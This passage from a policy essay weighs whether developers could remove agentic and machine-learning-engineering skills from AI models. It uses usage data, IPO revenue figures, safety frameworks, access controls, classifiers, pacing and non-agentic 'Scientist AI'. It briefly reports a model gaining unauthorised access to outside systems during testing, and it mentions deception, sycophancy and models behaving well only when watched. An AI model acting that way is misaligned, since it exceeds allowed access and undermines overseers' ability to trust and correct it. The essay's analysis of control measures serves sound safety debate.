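| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations that mainly produced code or other technical work | about 17% |
| Claude Code, October 2025 to April 2026 | Sessions spent writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents | 56% |
| ChatGPT consumer accounts, to mid-2025 | Messages about programming | 4.2% |

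Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. The ChatGPT figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who included OpenAI staff and outside economists. They also found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. This is the best evidence that a popular AI product could do without agentic skill, since hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT mainly for advice, information and help with writing. But the study excluded business customers and the API, and it predates most of the growth in agents.

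Counting conversations also understates how much agents matter commercially. Many business customers pay by the token, a small unit of text. In Anthropic's June data, a work conversation that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation and at least 15 times as many as a typical explanation. Customers also choose stronger models for agentic work. Opus, a class of Claude models with a higher price per token, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

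Agents are also useful to non-programmers. Anthropic found that people who wrote a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went back and forth with the model 13 times, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one request. Removing agentic skill would return these Claude Code users to the slower way of working.

### How much autonomy customers need

Most of these customers don't leave an agent alone for days. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. A typical session had about four turns, and the model took around ten actions per turn before the user replied. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the model made about 80% of those about how to do it.

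A developer would struggle to compromise by selling a model that can handle 40 actions but not 400, because both depend on the same reliability. If an agent makes an uncorrected error in 0.1% of its actions, and one such error ruins the job, it would finish a 40-action job 96% of the time and a 400-action job 67% of the time. To cut the success rate on the longer job to 10%, the developer would have to raise the error rate to almost 0.6%, and then more than a fifth of the 40-action jobs would fail too.

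The developer could limit the product instead of the model, for example by making the harness stop after a fixed number of actions until a person approves the next step. Such choices seem to have a large effect. In the June data, users gave the model more freedom in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, even when the model was the same, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This kind of limit would inconvenience fewer customers than removal would, although the analysis of Claude Code sessions left out agents that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The limit would also disappear if somebody ran the weights with different software.

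### What customers pay for

Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives the most detailed account of what such a company earns. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the third quarter it was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

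These totals don't separate coding from other work, so its share has to be inferred, partly from how the filing describes the products. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the filing, which divides the product line into a platform for building agents, a coding agent and an agent for office work. In September Anthropic began merging the office agent with its chat app. Every product in this line depends on agentic skill, so removing that skill from Claude would seriously weaken all of them.

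Prices also suggest that most of Anthropic's biggest accounts pay for programming or for products built on Claude. Business users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, or $900 a year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. A company would need more than 1,100 non-coding users to reach the first amount and more than 11,000 to reach the second, though some large companies do employ that many office workers.

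Older figures also show that coding was central to Anthropic's growth. When the company's annual revenue was about $4 billion, two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for roughly $1.2 billion of it, or 30%, sources told VentureBeat. That excludes everyone else who used Claude to program. The company has since grown many times over, and its five largest customers now provide about a quarter of revenue, so the 30% figure no longer holds.

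A developer that removed these skills could lose the revenue quickly. Fried notes that many customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond the current year, while Anthropic has promised to spend $637 billion on computing, including minimum payments it owes whether or not it needs the capacity. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, so losing 11% of revenue would have wiped out that profit if costs had stayed the same. Some costs would fall with usage, but coding alone probably brings in far more than 11% of revenue.

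Removal would hurt some companies more than others. A company that sells translation, tutoring or companionship could do without a good coding agent, and OpenAI's consumer business would probably suffer less than Anthropic's enterprise business. The commercial objection to removal is strongest for the developers with the most capable models, because those developers depend on customers who pay for difficult work.

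### The smaller market for dangerous biology

No usage report measures how many people ask for the kind of knowledge that *Deep Ignorance* filtered out, but the number must be small. Life scientists are a minority of users, and few of them work on dangerous pathogens. O'Brien proposed two versions of a model and assumed that more than 99% of users could manage with the filtered one.

Anthropic has already accepted a loss of this kind by selling Fable 5 with safeguards that make it unusable for professional biology research. But no comparable company sells its main model with debugging disabled.

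Even scientists may need agentic skill more than they need sensitive facts. Anthropic's November study of research use covered 207,049 sessions, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code were for analysing data. The study covered research in general, not only biology. Still, a biologist who spends half of their Claude Code sessions cleaning measurements, running statistical software and fixing scripts would probably notice sooner if the model lost agentic skill than if it lost some facts about virology.

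Revenue doesn't capture the moral side of this comparison, and a small market can still be an important one. If a model can't help with toxicology, a drug may reach patients late, which harms people who may never have used the model. But a developer can limit that harm by giving a few known laboratories an unfiltered version, which would be much harder to do for the millions of people who need a model that can carry out a plan.

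### Removing only machine learning engineering

Most programmers never train a language model, so an AI developer that removed machine learning skills from its model might hope to lose only the customers who do machine learning.

The available data give little indication of how many customers that would be. Anthropic's March report lists AI research among the requests from its longest-standing users, and its June report lists the design of AI agents among the Claude Code activities that grow most at weekends. So the demand comes partly from committed early customers and partly from people with their own projects. Neither report gives the share of revenue that comes from this work.

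The boundary would be hard to draw in data analysis, because much of that work is machine learning. Data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions between October and April, while the share spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. An analyst at a retailer might ask an agent to predict which customers will leave. The agent loads the records, trains a model on most of them and tests it on the rest. The accuracy is suspiciously high, so the agent investigates and finds a column that was filled in only after a customer had left. It removes the column and trains the model again. A researcher who fine-tunes a language model goes through the same steps and makes the same kind of mistake.

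A developer could try to remove a model's skill with the libraries that people use to train neural networks. Hospitals use those libraries to read scans, and banks use them to detect fraud. Removing only the skills used to make general AI systems more capable would spare these customers, but most of the work looks the same whatever its purpose. For example, a model that can write a script to load scans faster can also write one to load a language model's training data faster.

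Developers could draw a clearer line at scale, by removing only the skills needed to train a model across thousands of processors. Hardly anyone outside the AI industry does this, so a developer that removed them would lose few sales. But the customers who do need these skills are mostly AI developers, and the largest of them have strong models of their own. The removal would therefore miss the companies where a loop of AI systems improving AI systems is most likely to begin. It might slow down smaller developers that have plenty of hardware and no comparable model, which is a real benefit, though a narrower one than the proposal seems to imply.

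### The cost to safety research

AI safety researchers also train models, run experiments on them and debug the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

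An agent without machine learning engineering skills could not have done this, because testing an idea meant training a model and measuring what changed. The result covers failures that the researchers already knew how to measure, which suit an agent that can try many things and keep what scores well. We can infer less from it about the problems that worry people most, such as a model that behaves well only when it believes somebody is watching. Agents are also poor judges of which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated 77% for people.

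Whether the loss to safety research outweighs the benefit of removal depends on whether agents help safety work or capability work more. If they speed up both equally, dangerous systems and safeguards both arrive sooner, and it isn't obvious who is better off. Capability research may gain more, because a computer can check a higher test score more easily than it can check whether a model is trustworthy. Someone who believes this could reasonably accept the loss to safety research in order to slow everything down.

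Removing these skills would hurt outside safety researchers more than those who work for developers. A developer could let its own safety staff use the fully trained internal copy, but universities, non-profit groups and government institutes would have only the public version or open-weight models, even though they check the developers' work. Vetted access could solve this for established groups but would help newcomers least.

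### The models inside the laboratories

The danger from AI R&D comes largely from models that developers use themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic produced more code per person as agents spread, and individual employees produced more when they adopted new tools. Human attention had become the limit. Even staff outside technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

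The study shows where the agents are, and a weaker public model would leave all of them in place. It doesn't show that AI research has sped up by any particular factor, because an agent hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human work and the study covers sales and contracts as well as research.

Anthropic also has a strong reason to keep these skills. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and a claim that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. This is a commentator's interpretation, but a developer with anything like that plan won't remove machine learning engineering from the copy its researchers use. It could remove the skill from the copy it sells, but that would leave the AI R&D danger inside the company much the same.

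The one good argument for removal is that public models also help other developers, including ones that take fewer precautions. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation by other developers. With revenue of about $33 billion, those customers would have paid $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, a large sum even if only part of it was for distillation. Other developers could not distill agentic skill from a public model that lacked it. Removal would then help the leading company keep its lead over rivals, and whether that makes the world safer depends on what the company does with the lead.

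The danger from autonomy is less concentrated, because millions of people run public agents that can delete a customer's files or break into systems they were not supposed to access. A less capable public model would reduce that risk directly. Developers' own tests can also go wrong. According to Nolan, the filing discloses incidents in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing.

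### What the safety frameworks ask for

The frontier safety frameworks treat weapons and AI R&D differently because the harm could come from different people. A developer worries that a customer or a thief could use its model for weapons, but with AI R&D it also has to worry about its own use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set these main requirements.

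| Developer | Weapons | AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misuse, and security against theft | Security against theft at the first danger level; at the second, a halt to development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards against misuse, and moderate security against theft | Stronger security against theft, and a safety case that also covers large internal deployments |
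| Anthropic | Safeguards against misuse, and security against theft | Security against theft, and an argument that the company has dealt with the risks of a misaligned model |

The levels in the right-hand column are high. OpenAI's first level is a model that helps every researcher at the company as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. Its second is a model that can improve itself without people, or that achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short.

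These frameworks mostly specify how strong protections must be and let developers choose the method. The companies' choices for particular models are therefore better evidence of how they use data filtering. OpenAI used it for its open-weight model, while Anthropic preferred classifiers. For AI R&D, the frameworks rely on security, oversight and, in the extreme case, stopping development. Shah and colleagues regard removal as the ideal for dangerous capabilities in general, but Google DeepMind's framework does not require models to be bad at research.

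Developers may have avoided removal because they would lose too much by it, and a framework written by the company it restrains is weak evidence that no better safeguard exists. However, the technical evidence gives them a better reason not to remove AI R&D skills than not to remove weapons knowledge, because they could filter out pathogen papers now, while nobody has shown how to filter out debugging.

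### Restricting access instead of skill

The alternatives leave the skill in the weights and limit who can use it, for what, and when.

Verified access gives the full model only to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. This suits biology, where people with a good reason to ask usually belong to a laboratory the developer can contact, but it works badly for machine learning engineering, where the applicants with the most convincing reason to want a skilled research agent are the AI companies whose research the restriction is meant to slow. Checking customers is also difficult in practice. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so part of the checking would have to go through them. Anthropic also identified the customers behind that 5% to 7% of revenue only after they had paid for their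 use.

Classifiers also suit biology better than machine learning engineering, because a question about making a pathogen spread more easily is recognisable on its own, while a single step in a research project usually isn't. Anthropic explains that Claude Code breaks a programming job into smaller calls to the model, and that its own analysis labels these as separate tasks. A classifier that checked one call at a time might process only a file edit or an error message. It would need the whole session to determine that the file belonged to a training run, and would then have to judge the run's purpose, which is the same problem that makes the boundary hard to draw. Checking whole sessions is still easier than changing the weights, because the developer can correct a bad rule the next day.

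Weight security protects the file that contains the model from theft, but it doesn't prevent misuse by people with authorized access. It matters more for agentic skill than for many other abilities, because someone who steals the weights gets a capable research agent that runs without classifiers, limits or records. This is presumably why Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection for models that can speed up AI research than for models that help with weapons.

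Pacing is the only one of these measures aimed at the developer's own research. In October Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would place outside evaluators inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The company then went somewhat further on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

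The 14-day wait directly addresses the problem that removal misses. The new model keeps all its skills, and safety staff have two weeks to test it while the researchers who would use it to build its successor continue with the previous model. The company has to decide which projects count as capabilities research, but it knows its own projects, and it doesn't have to decide which skills count as machine learning engineering.

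If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, it grows by only about 9% during a two-week wait. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models the six-week training delay and estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The value of the two-week wait therefore depends mostly on what the tests find and whether the company would extend it after a bad result. The wait is also self-imposed, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had used the new model in an experiment before the two weeks were over.

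### Building less autonomous systems from the start

Some researchers would rather not build general agents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes narrower and less autonomous systems among its recommended research directions. The reasoning is that danger comes from a combination of high ability, wide scope and freedom to act, and that a system without one of these is much easier to control. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can outperform any person at that task and still have no way to pursue a plan.

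Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who also led the Consensus, has proposed the most detailed version, called Scientist AI. He, Cohen and colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system proposes theories that could explain what people have observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both work with probabilities, so when several theories fit the evidence, the answer should reflect their disagreement instead of being falsely confident in one. The system is meant to have no goals in the world and take no actions in it.

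Such a system could still help scientists choose between explanations or design an experiment. It could also check agents that others build, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues want to train towards a different aim from the beginning, whereas removal tries to take agentic skill out of a model that is otherwise trained in the ordinary way.

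One objection is that a system that only answers questions can easily be turned into an agent. A short program can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. If the system is good at predicting what a skilled engineer would do next, the program could use it to do much of an engineer's work. The system's lack of goals would still help, because it would have no reason of its own to deceive its users, but the goals would now come from whoever wrote the program.

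Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes an economic objection. It argues that agents will beat systems that only advise, partly because a person who must approve every step is slow, and partly because a system that chooses its own experiments learns faster. Anthropic's internal figures fit the first reason, since human attention has become the limit there. The usage data fit the argument less neatly, because customers still make most of the decisions about what to do, and a large majority of ChatGPT messages in 2025 were requests that an adviser could meet. There is a market for advice, though it pays less per person than the market for finished work.

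Low autonomy also addresses only some of the danger. In METR's experiment on a fine-tuning script, people chose what to try, and the better model still nearly halved the time they needed. A Scientist AI that excelled at explaining why training runs failed would speed up AI research too, even with a person at every step. Bengio and colleagues could reply that people who take part in each step can decide to stop, which nobody can do in a loop that runs faster than they can read. That reply works only if the developers want to stop and their rivals don't sell the agent they declined to build.
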